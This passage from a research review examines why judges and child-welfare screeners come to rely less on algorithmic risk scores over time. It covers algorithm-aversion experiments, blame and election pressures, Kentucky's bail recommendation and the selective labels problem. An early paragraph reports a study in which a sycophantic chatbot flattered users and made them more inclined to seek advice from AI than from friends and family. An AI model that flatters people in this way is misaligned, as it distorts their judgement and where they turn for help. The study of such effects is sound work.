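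The evidence from bail fits this pattern fairly well. In Kentucky, non-financial release rose and then fell after both the 2011 law and the 2013 change of instrument, and in Travis County the effect seems to have lasted about two months. Allegheny County fits less well, because screeners there were still investigating more of the highest-risk families 17 months after the launch. The "mandatory" flag may have kept reminding them. A direct test would be to repeat the training in randomly chosen courts and check whether reliance recovered only there.

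Studies of AI chatbots give weak evidence that reliance doesn't depend on novelty. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal problems with a chatbot. People given a flattering chatbot became slightly more inclined to seek advice from AI relative to friends and family than people given a neutral one. The shift appeared early and lasted all three weeks. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who used generative AI more often in daily life relied more on its advice in an event-planning task. If novelty were the main reason for relying on it, frequent users should have relied on it less. However, people who like AI advice probably also use it more, and asking a chatbot for help is very different from applying a county's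 risk score to a stranger.

### When the score repeats what the judge already knows

In a trial like Dane County's, a judge may learn the scoring rules and apply them even when no score is shown. The judge would then seem to rely less on the score, but a judge who still accepts the rules should keep making the kinds of decisions the score first prompted.

People do seem to learn from an algorithm's estimates as they use them. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants made a series of risk predictions, and one group saw the algorithm's estimate every time. The predictions this group made before seeing the estimate came to resemble the algorithm's. People who received no advice predicted a risk of zero in 10.5% of cases. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who always saw its estimates learned to almost never predict it. Participants who saw the estimate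 only in selected cases improved their predictions more than those who always saw it.

This kind of learning makes the weight of advice hard to interpret. The screener in the earlier example moved from 40% to 30% after seeing a score equivalent to 20%, which is a weight of 0.5. Suppose a year later the screener starts at 22% for a similar family with the same score and stays there. The weight of advice has dropped to zero, yet the final estimate is now two points from the score instead of ten.

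The measured weight people give to advice also depends on the method of averaging. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports that forecasters gave a company's AI system an average weight of 0.38 when each person counted equally, and 0.65 when rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast counted more. If first forecasts move closer to the advice over time, the two methods could show different trends in the same data.

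Kentucky's decline doesn't fit this explanation. Judges who had learned and accepted the scoring rules would have kept releasing low-risk defendants without cash bail, but many judges went back to setting small amounts. Learning is harder to rule out in Virginia. The gap at the cutoff shrank there, but by one count judges still diverted a steady share of low-risk defendants for years.

### Losing trust after visible errors

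People may be less forgiving of a mistake by a machine than of the same mistake by a person. This can lead to algorithm aversion, a tendency to prefer human judgement to a statistical prediction that performs better. If judges share this tendency, they should rely less on a score after seeing it fail, and the drop should be largest among judges who have seen the most failures.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested the idea in five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 participants acted as university admissions officers and forecast business students' class ranks from a few facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Three groups first went through 15 practice cases. One group saw how far off their own forecasts were, another saw how far off the model's were, and the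 third saw both. A fourth group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even though it was more accurate than the participants. Among people who saw both the model's practice forecasts and their own, the model missed by 23 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for choosing themselves. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had skipped the practice and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own errors did not clearly lower people's confidence in themselves.

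The other experiments gave similar results. In two of them, participants ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In another, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Across all five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform, although in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

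Unrealistic expectations may be part of the cause. In the largest experiment, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) also mentions inflated expectations as a possible reason for algorithm aversion, along with doubts that an algorithm can learn from its mistakes. If so, telling judges during training how many low-risk defendants to expect to fail might help them keep more trust in a score.

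Participants in these experiments made one choice that covered all their remaining forecasts, whereas a judge can follow the score in one case and override it in the next. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Judges already have that freedom, so judges who see the score make errors might give it less weight without abandoning it.

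### When people prefer the algorithm

People who haven't seen an algorithm fail often prefer its advice to a person's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph and gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Participants who were told the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among those told it came from other people. In a version of the airline task, 88% of participants preferred to stake their bonus on an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66% preferred it over their own.

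These results are compatible with algorithm aversion, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen how well the algorithm performed. In the 2015 experiments, people who had seen no forecasts also chose the model at least as often as the human. Together, the results suggest that reliance starts fairly high and drops when people see the model make errors, much as non-financial release did in Kentucky.

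Judges may not start with as much trust, though. Logg and colleagues also compared 301 members of the public with 70 American national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. They resembled the Pennsylvania judges who ignored their sentencing tool from the start more than the Kentucky judges who changed their decisions and later went back to their old ones.

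### Reliance over many rounds

In the experiment closest to court work, reported in *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated jail time in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI model that was accurate for some participants and inaccurate for others. Participants trusted the accurate model more. Their trust, as measured by their behaviour, did not decline over the 20 cases, and their reported trust in the accurate model increased.

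In an investment game described in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants at first adopted advice from an algorithm and from a human adviser at similar rates, 58% and 56%. By the seventh day of the game, the algorithm's rate was about 16 percentage points higher. After a conspicuous failure that day, the rates fell to 54% for the algorithm and 56% for the human. The failure reduced adoption of the algorithm's advice more, but left it only slightly below its starting rate.

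*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether feedback matters. Students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four discussions.

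In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each discussion. When an adviser that was always right disagreed with them, the share who adopted its answer rose from 80% in the first round to 95% in the fourth. The share fell from 77% to 54% when the adviser was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% when it was always wrong. Each percentage is based on only about 20 students, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

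In the second experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and their reliance did not change systematically. In the fifth discussion, 90% adopted the answer of an adviser that had been right four times, and 89% adopted the answer of one that had been wrong four times, even though students rated the second adviser as wrong more often.

In a third experiment, 420 students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. About half of them got a one-line hint instead of a conversation, which is closer to how a judge receives a risk score. In the fifth round, the adviser always argued against an answer the student had confidently got right. The table shows how often students gave up their correct answer.

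| Form of advice | Adviser's record in four rounds | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

When students got feedback, they relied much more on an adviser with a good record, whether it conversed with them or only gave a hint. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it. Students also gave much less weight to hints than to conversations, so people probably rely less on a bare score than on a chatbot.

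Jones and colleagues found no general aversion to machines. In a fourth experiment with feedback, students followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, and a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones.

### Why an accurate score can look bad

People who see the answers can soon tell whether an adviser is always right or always wrong. A risk score is much harder to evaluate, because some failures are expected even when the forecast is correct, and judges see only some of the results.

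Suppose a judge releases 1,000 low-risk defendants, each correctly scored as having a 10% risk of missing court or committing a new offence. About 100 of them will do one or the other. The judge may see each of these cases as an error in the score, even though an accurate forecast implies about 100 of them. The other 900 defendants cause no trouble and attract little attention.

Now suppose the judge detains another 1,000 defendants, each with a correctly forecast risk of 40%. If released, 600 of them would have attended court and committed no offence, but nobody can identify or count them. Because of this selective labels problem, the judge has seen 100 failures after release but no sign of the 600 unnecessary detentions. Logg and colleagues point out that hiring has the same problem, since an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed.

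Selective labels also make overrides look better than they are. Suppose the judge had detained 300 of the 1,000 low-risk defendants against the recommendation, choosing them no better than at random. About 70 of the 700 released defendants would fail, but none of the 300 detained could. The judge would see 70 failures after following the score and none after overriding it. The overrides would have prevented about 30 failures, but they would also have detained about 270 people who would not have failed.

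A judge is likely to see a failure early even when the risk forecast is correct. If each released defendant has a 10% risk and the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of the first 10 fails is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. For the first 20, it is 88%. But even after 50 releases, a judge often couldn't tell whether a 10% forecast was correct or only half the true risk. Among 50 defendants, a true risk of 10% will nearly always produce between one and nine failures, while a true risk of 20% will produce nine or fewer about 44% of the time.

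A better formula could reduce such failures but not eliminate them. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on algorithm aversion concerns predictions of what people will do, where some uncertainty always remains, so every forecaster makes mistakes. Labels may make the disappointment worse. Kentucky's judges saw the words "low risk" without the score, and they could easily have read those words as a promise.

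If visible errors drive the decline, judges should become stricter, because they see failures only among the people they release. Kentucky's return to cash bail fits this prediction, but fear of blame would also make judges stricter. The timing is plausible for bail, since a defendant can miss court within weeks. It is less plausible for Virginia's early decline, because that score predicts new convictions over three years, and many failures would have come too late to cause the decline.

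### From the laboratory to the courtroom

Judges and screeners may never learn the outcomes that would change their minds about a score. A released defendant who commits a new offence may come before a different judge months later, and Allegheny's screeners did not normally hear what happened to a family. So the results from studies without feedback may be the better guide, and they suggest that reliance stays steady. Every judge could still hear about a notorious case in the news, but they would learn little from it about the score's overall record.

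The experiments were also brief, and little was at stake. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes. Participants in the admissions experiments could earn at most $10 extra for accurate forecasts, and their errors didn't affect anyone's freedom. These studies can show that people respond to visible errors, but not how fast a judge's habits change over five years on the bench.

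Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, give reasons for and against applying results from laypeople to officials. Officials have specialised knowledge and a professional identity that affect how they respond to scores. But judges share many of laypeople's cognitive and racial biases, and Green and Chen report that lay participants in similar experiments used risk scores much as real judges do. The paper also cites an experiment in which 340 judges made sentencing decisions about invented defendants. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a well-off one.

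Scores often have modest effects on laypeople's predictions, as they do in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. In an earlier experiment, Green and Chen (2019) found that people who saw risk scores predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the scores alone.

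Green and Chen's 2021 experiment suggests that studies that ask only for predictions can miss how scores change decisions. They had 2,140 online participants make decisions about either pretrial detention or government loans for home improvements. Seeing a score made participants' predictions more accurate, but it also changed how much a given level of risk counted in their decisions. In the pretrial task, participants became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, they became more cautious at every level of risk and approved 8.3% less aid.

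When researchers apply the weight of advice to predictions, it measures only how much a score changes a person's own forecast. After five years, a judge might still believe the score as much as on the first day but let it count for less in deciding whom to release. An experiment that asked only for forecasts would miss that change.

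## Do conflicting aims, blame and weak enforcement pull judges back?

A judge can trust a risk score as much as before and still act on it less, because voters, victims, prosecutors and the press may blame the judge for a bail decision. The legislature that set the cutoff may also have wanted more releases than the judge does, and the judge may face no penalty for overriding the score's recommendation. These pressures can keep reliance low for years, but they can make it fall only if they grow after the score is introduced or if something that held them back weakens. Most of the evidence explains why reliance is low rather than why it would decline.

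### A recommendation without new information

Judges in Kentucky could already hear a defendant's risk level on the bail call when House Bill 463 added a recommendation. This offers an unusual chance to separate pressure from information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies the effect of adding the recommendation, using about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013.

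The legislature plainly wanted judges to grant non-financial release more often. It recommended such release in 90% of cases, but judges had been granting it in only 32%. Albright calculates that, to match the judges' existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. A judge could therefore accept every prediction and still object to the policy, as Virginia's judges seem to have done with young defendants.

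Albright tests two theories of why recommendations might change judges' decisions. If recommendations only give judges information, the 2011 law should have had no effect, because judges already had the risk levels. If they also change the consequences a judge faces for a decision, non-financial release should have risen for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation.

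In the model behind the second theory, non-financial release risks a visible failure, such as a missed court date or a new offence, for which the public may blame the judge. Cash bail risks jailing someone who can't pay. The judge grants non-financial release when

chance of failure × cost of a visible failure < chance of detention × cost of detention.

These are harms to the judge's reputation, not to the defendant or the public. In the model, nobody blames a judge who set cash bail if the defendant pays it and then offends, because the strict choice looks right in hindsight.

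Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of failing if released, and cash bail would keep the defendant in jail half the time. The judge assigns a loss of 30 to a visible failure and 10 to a detention. The expected loss is 0.2 × 30 = 6 for release and 0.5 × 10 = 5 for cash bail, so the judge sets cash bail. Then the legislature recommends release. The judge can now point to the law if the defendant fails, which reduces the loss from a failure to 20. The expected loss for release falls to 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the judge releases the defendant. The judge's forecast is still 20%, but the highest risk the judge will accept has risen from about 17% (5 ÷ 30) to 25% (5 ÷ 20).

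### What the recommendation changed

Albright first used difference-in-differences, with high-risk defendants as the comparison group. Non-financial release rose by about 15 percentage points more for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk ones. That is about half of the 31% rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants before the law. Albright excluded offences for which the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, so the result doesn't depend on those cases disappearing from bail hearings.

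Judges granted non-financial release more often at every score from 0 to 13. The rate rose by about 15 percentage points from 60% at a score of 0, and by about 10 percentage points from 18% at a score of 13.

The second design compares defendants on either side of the cutoff between 13 and 14 points. Albright measured the gap in non-financial release at the cutoff before the law and subtracted it from the gap afterwards. The later gap alone would be misleading, because the two groups already differed before the law. They had different labels ("moderate" and "high"), and those just above the cutoff were more likely to have a felony conviction.

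| Cutoff | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate/high, where the recommendation ends | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low/moderate, where the recommendation is the same on both sides | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The 6.2 points may not all come from the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored until then. At the lower cutoff, where only the label changes, the gap before the law was 80% as large as the gap after it. Albright infers that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases, though this figure is rough because it rests on less than three months of data from before the law. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points. Judges granted non-financial release to only 16% of defendants just above the cutoff where the recommendation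 changes, so the recommendation raised the rate by 30% to 40%.

Albright's results for the easiest cases largely answer another objection, that the recommendation may have given judges new information about risk. Judges heard "moderate", not a probability, so a recommendation to release might have told them that a moderate risk was smaller than they had thought. But non-financial release also rose by about 15 points, from a base of 66%, among defendants charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, and judges hardly needed to be told that these defendants were low risk.

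There is strong evidence that the recommendation changed decisions without telling judges much that was new, but weaker evidence that blame was the reason. McKay quotes Albright's explanation that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". But the statute also required that courts "shall order" non-financial release, and some judges may simply have obeyed it. Others may have come to see detention as more harmful. In the numerical example, raising the weight on detention from 10 to 15 raises the weight on cash bail from 5 to 7.5, and the judge releases the defendant even if the weight on a failure stays at 30. The decision depends on the ratio of the weights on detention and failure, so data on decisions can't show which one changed. Albright is suitably broad in the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, describing the results as consistent with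 recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions" without mentioning liability.

The evidence that blame pulls judges away from risk scores is mostly anecdotal. Albright cites a report that New York judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Blame can also push officials to follow the scores. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal after low bail for a man who later killed, partly because the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment. The shorter sentences for rape that followed the introduction of Virginia's sex-offence score are a further hint that blame matters.

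### Judges who responded less

The 2024 version of the paper includes an analysis by race that the 2025 version leaves out. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores got non-financial release at similar rates. Albright estimates that the recommendation then raised the rate for white defendants by 17.5 percentage points, but the rise for Black defendants was only 9.4 points. Judges therefore overrode the same recommendation more often for Black defendants.

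Most of this gap came from differences between judges, not from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. When Albright allowed each judge's response to the law to differ, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Black defendants make up less than 5% of cases in over half of Kentucky's counties and more than 30% in a handful. When the Black share of a judge's defendants was 10 points higher, the judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points smaller.

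Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political cover in more racially mixed places. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for whether a county was rural, so it could instead reflect something else about cities, such as more crowded dockets or closer press coverage. Whatever its cause, the relationship existed from the start, so it helps explain why some judges never relied much on the recommendation, but not why others stopped.

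### Could the protection wear off?

If a recommendation protects judges from blame, that protection could weaken. The public may forget that the legislature asked for more releases, or the politicians who backed the law may leave office. A judge may also see newspapers blame a colleague for a serious crime by a released defendant, even though the colleague followed the recommendation.

In the numerical example, the judge would return to cash bail before losing all the protection the recommendation gave. The recommendation lowered the judge's penalty for a failure from 30 to 20. Once that penalty rises above 25, release is worse for the judge than cash bail, so the judge reverts while still believing the score. For a defendant with a 17% risk, the judge would not revert until the penalty had passed 29. If fading protection caused the decline, each judge should therefore have returned to cash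 bail first for the riskiest defendants whom the recommendation covered. If judges merely stopped thinking about the recommendation, there is less reason to expect that order.

There is some evidence that the consequences of a failure can suddenly become more serious. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Albright and Esthappan (2024) cite research showing that judges make harsher decisions after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. This shows how a scare affects judges, but a passing scare would cause a temporary dip in their reliance on risk scores rather than a decline lasting years.

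Albright reports monthly estimates for the two years after the law but doesn't test whether the recommendation's protection faded or discuss whether the estimates shrank. The paper's averages still roughly limit how much the protection could have faded early. Non-financial release for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants first rose by about 15 to 20 points, and the average effect over the whole period was about 15. If the effect had begun at 20 points and fallen steadily to zero by mid-2013, the average would have been 10. An average of 15 is consistent with a steady fall from 20 to 10 or, if the effect began at 15, with no fall.

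So at least half of the effect probably lasted for the first two years. This is compatible with Stevenson's finding that more than half of the gain in non-financial release had disappeared by January 2016, but it makes it less likely that judges quickly returned to their old habits. High-risk defendants are an imperfect comparison group because judges released so few of them without cash bail that a general increase in strictness could hardly lower their rate. Some of that increase would therefore look like judges relying less on the recommendation.

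### When judges defer to the score

Judges' own accounts support the idea that scores protect them from blame. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts (44% of the judges assigned to pretrial hearings there) and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. One judge admitted sometimes using the score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. Judges in one county spoke of a "newspaper rule", which meant avoiding any decision that might put them in the next day's paper.

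Judges could also openly set the score aside with little consequence. Most of the hearings that Esthappan watched began with the judge saying that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When the score was inconvenient, judges said "despite the risk score" and gave a brief reason. They worried about releasing a high-risk defendant who then offended, but Esthappan found no comparable scrutiny when they detained a low-risk one. Albright's model depends on the same imbalance.

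The weight judges gave a score depended heavily on the charge. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old accused of possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Garcia also distrusted low scores in cases with weapons or victims, which the tool did not count. Months after the interview, Esthappan saw Garcia interrupt a public defender who was citing a low score. The defendant was charged with felony battery involving an extended magazine, which holds more ammunition than usual, and Garcia ordered detention. Many other judges treated certain serious charges as exceptions to the score.

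Judge Miller advised following the score for "somebody that you're going to give a [recognizance bond] to" and using more discretion with everyone else. Judges who took this literally would often agree with the score but rely on it little, because they would defer to it mainly after deciding on release. Their rate of agreement would also depend on the mix of charges, so a court that began to see more gun cases would appear to be relying on the score less even if no judge had changed how they made decisions.

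Esthappan concludes that judges use scores selectively to legitimise punitive decisions. The interviews are better evidence of selective use than of punitive use, since Judge Hall used the score to resist a victim's demand for detention. Interviews also can't show how often judges use scores in each way, and Esthappan acknowledges that they don't systematically measure the effect on releases. Each court was already using its tool before the interviews began, so the interviews don't show how judges behaved when it was new.

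Judges were more sceptical in the Southern county, where they hardly knew the pretrial officers who prepared the scores. If familiarity with those officers matters, staff turnover could weaken reliance even if the tool and the judges stayed the same.

### Elections and appointments

Stevenson and Doleac argue that Kentucky and Virginia both choose judges in ways that reward them for seeming tough on crime. Kentucky's judges run in nonpartisan elections, while Virginia's legislature appoints circuit judges for eight-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. Stevenson and Doleac cite research showing that judges pass harsher sentences as an election approaches, and they report that 29 states elect their trial judges.

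They contrast both states with New Jersey, where the jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk score. New Jersey's governor appoints its judges, and both governors in office around the time of the reform supported it. The contrast is suggestive, but the reform changed much more than the use of a score, and one state can't show how much of the fall was due to the way it chooses judges.

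Elections explain low reliance better than they explain a steady decline. If judges became stricter only before elections, reliance should recover afterwards. The timing in Kentucky doesn't fit well either, because the judges in Albright's analysis had stood in the 2010 general election and the decline began soon after June 2011, early in their terms. An approaching election might have contributed to later declines, but checking that would require matching each judge's decisions to the date of the next election.

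Judges also feel political pressure without an election. In Esthappan's study, the Southern and Western judges stood for re-election, yet judges in the other two counties seemed more worried about how the public would view their use of scores. Those two counties were having public fights over bail reform. A similar fight could start years after a court adopts a score, so it could cause a decline in use, which a permanent system of elections could not.

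### Overrides that cost almost nothing

Kentucky judges had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, but Albright reports that saying "flight risk" to the pretrial officer on the phone was enough. Like Virginia's rules, this requirement gave judges little incentive to follow a recommendation they disliked.

But overriding was just as easy in 2011 as in 2016, and the 2012 amendment did not make it any harder, so the ease of overriding can't have caused the decline by itself. It did mean that once judges' enthusiasm or their protection from blame began to fade, they could go back to cash bail by saying just two words.

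Albright's study of Administrative Release, Kentucky's automatic programme for minor cases, found no early slump, but under that programme nobody can override at the first decision. The finding is therefore little evidence of how milder measures would work, such as requiring a written explanation or a supervisor's approval.

Enforcement can also weaken informally. A chief judge may ask about overrides in the first year and then stop, or a court may stop circulating figures on them. Esthappan links Kentucky's decline to fading bureaucratic support for the tool. Lost support would explain a decline better than the wording of the law does, but testing this would require a record of what administrators did each year.

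Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions in eight American jurisdictions and found that pretrial officers, as well as judges, can override risk scores. A decline in the use of scores could therefore begin with the officers, as it may have done in Travis County.

### What are the old habits?

A risk score may have no obvious place in the routine of a bail hearing. ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021) draws on interviews with 21 New York judges, nine prosecutors and five defence lawyers. ideas42, which applies behavioural science to public policy, was helping to redesign the city's score. The existing assessment was a sheet of paper in the case packet. Nobody in the courtroom argued for it, and no step in the hearing required the judge to look at it.

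Judges typically formed an impression from the papers before the hearing, then listened for reasons to keep or change it. When the interviewers asked how likely a defendant should be to return to court to justify release, one judge replied, "I have never thought about it that way." ideas42 also argues that the prosecutor's request anchors judges, who feel they need reasons to depart from it but not to follow it. That argument rests on general psychological research, not a measurement of New York decisions. It can't explain Kentucky's decline, because prosecutors took no part in the first bail call there.

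The redesigned sheet put the recommendation at the bottom because many judges flipped through the packet from the bottom right corner. It also recommended release on recognizance for 88% of people, up from 35% under the old sheet. This change could lower judges' agreement with release recommendations even if they decided every case as before, because many people now recommended for release would not have been under the old sheet. Part of the disagreement in New York may therefore reflect more lenient recommendations rather than growing neglect of the score.

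Judges' habits may also be more specific than a general preference for cash bail. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 bail decisions made by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, from 2020 to 2025. Most were in the more serious misdemeanour cases, where county rules still required an individual hearing. The magistrates granted a personal bond, which requires no money up front, in 17.5% of the cases.

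Manchanda and colleagues tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, earlier warrants and pending charges. They found all the simple trees that fitted nearly as well as the best one, then removed the cases that none of these trees predicted correctly, about 18% of the total. In a sample of 100 removed cases, they found form errors, records from other counties, or details from the hearing that the data did not include. After the removals, trees no more than five questions deep reproduced at least 85% of the decisions of 17 of the 21 magistrates.

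Removing the hardest cases makes the magistrates look more rule-bound than they were. If a tree fails on the removed 18% and correctly predicts 85% of the rest, it accounts for only about 70% of all the decisions. Before the removals, the best tree for each magistrate correctly predicted about 60% to 99% of decisions, so simple rules describe some magistrates very well and others only loosely.

The rules also differed from one magistrate to another. Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases and found that the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Age mattered for every magistrate, but in different ways. For defendants aged 24 or under, the trees for two of the magistrates produced opposite results in 94% of cases.

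If Kentucky's judges are similar, their "prior ways" were many different rules, and a return to them would look different from one courtroom to another. A judge whose old rule already released most low-risk defendants would have changed little by returning to it. A judge who had routinely set a few hundred dollars of bail for anyone with a pending charge could have dropped that rule in 2011 and resumed it a year later. Other judges may have settled on a new rule, such as following the recommendation for misdemeanours only. The statewide rate of non-financial release could fall by the same amount whether judges resumed an old rule or adopted a new one.

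One way to tell these apart would be to fit a rule to each judge's decisions before the 2011 law and apply it to later cases. If judges returned to old habits, the old rules should predict their decisions poorly just after the law and better later. We can't tell from the Harris County results whether judges' rules are stable enough for this, because Manchanda and colleagues pooled six years of decisions for each magistrate. Even within that period, the same magistrate decided the two cases differently in about a quarter of the matched pairs of similar cases.

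## When people override a score, are their decisions better or worse?

A judge who returns to an old rule may be ignoring good advice or correcting a bad recommendation. If overrides make decisions worse, relying less on the tool leads to more missed court dates and new offences for the same number of people in jail, or more people in jail for the same number of offences. If overrides make decisions better, judges may be relying on the tool less because they have learned when to ignore it. We can't tell which is happening from the share of recommendations that judges override.

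### Arguments for and against discretion

The usual argument for leaving the decision to a person is that the person knows things the score leaves out. The PSA's nine factors don't show that the shoplifting defendant from the earlier example missed court because of a hospital stay, or has since started drug treatment, but a judge who hears this can adjust for it. Allegheny's screeners seem to have made similar adjustments when they saw scores that were too low because of a software fault.

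Judges also have aims other than prediction, as Virginia's judges showed when they spared young defendants. Even a judge who cares only about preventing crime needs to know more than a defendant's risk. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, point out that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released, but not whether cash bail would change it. Some high-risk defendants would commit a new offence only if released without bail. Others would do so whatever the judge decided, and others still only if the judge set bail, perhaps because they lost a job while in jail. A judge who could tell these groups apart would have good reason to override an accurate score, but it is not obvious that judges can.

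The argument against discretion is that judges' errors affect their decisions along with their knowledge. Some errors are noise. In Harris County, the same magistrate reached different results in about a quarter of matched pairs of similar cases, and unrecorded facts probably don't explain all of those differences. Judges may also be biased against some defendants, or give too much weight to vivid facts, such as a violent crime in the week's news.

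### The same override rate in two courts

Suppose two courts each see 1,000 defendants. In both, the score recommends releasing 800 people and detaining 200. If released, 15% of the first group and 40% of the second would miss court or commit a new offence. A court that followed every recommendation would have 120 such failures.

Each court instead detains 100 of the people recommended for release and releases 100 of those recommended for detention. Both courts override 20% of the recommendations and still release 800 people. In Court A, the judges use what they hear at the hearing to pick out low-scoring defendants who are risky and high-scoring defendants who are fairly safe. In Court B, the judges' choices are no better than random.

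| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures if the court followed every recommendation | 120 | 120 |
| Failures avoided by detaining 100 people against the recommendation | 40 | 15 |
| Failures added by releasing 100 people against the recommendation | 20 | 40 |
| Failures with overrides | 100 | 145 |

The overrides prevent 20 failures in Court A and add 25 in Court B. If judges in both courts overrode the score less often, failures would rise in Court A and fall in Court B.

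A real court could not fill in this table because, with selective labels, nobody would see the 40 failures that Court A avoided or the 15 that Court B avoided. The example keeps the number of releases fixed because a court could otherwise have fewer failures just by detaining more people, even if its judges were no better at judging risk.

### The New York simulation

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, made the early case for large gains from algorithms. They trained an algorithm on past bail cases in New York City to predict who would miss court, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. In their simulation, letting the algorithm choose whom to detain reduced missed court dates by up to about 25% with the same share of defendants jailed, or reduced the share jailed by up to about 42% with no increase in missed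 court dates.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes partly by using differences between judges. Lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would detain, so their cases show how such people behave when released. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm detain the riskiest until its release rate matched that of stricter judges. They could then count failures among the remaining defendants, because all of them had been released.

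One objection is that judges pursue more than one aim. A judge may detain someone who is likely to come to court because the victim is in danger, or release a riskier defendant whose children have no other carer. If researchers count only missed court dates, both choices look like mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues partly answered this objection by showing that the algorithm could reduce violent crime and racial disparities at the same time. They could not rule out that judges were pursuing aims that court records don't capture. Their simulation also didn't show what would happen if judges saw the algorithm's predictions and could override them.

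### Comparing each judge with the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, published in the Review of Economic Studies, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who were free to override a risk score. The main findings are the same as in their 2023 working paper, which explains the method in detail. The judges worked in a big mid-Atlantic city that had adopted a pretrial risk score earlier than most places. Release rates fell sharply at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, which shows that the judges relied on it to some extent. But they often overrode it, for both low-scoring and high-scoring defendants.

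A judge might override the score because they want to release more or fewer people than it recommends, or because they disagree about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues wanted to measure only the second. They therefore compared each judge with an imaginary version of the court in which the algorithm released the same share of defendants as that judge, starting with the lowest scores. The effect of the judge's discretion is

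failure rate among people the judge released − failure rate among people the algorithm would have released.

A failure here is a missed court date or a new arrest before trial. A positive number means the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did, but preferred a different release rate, would get zero.

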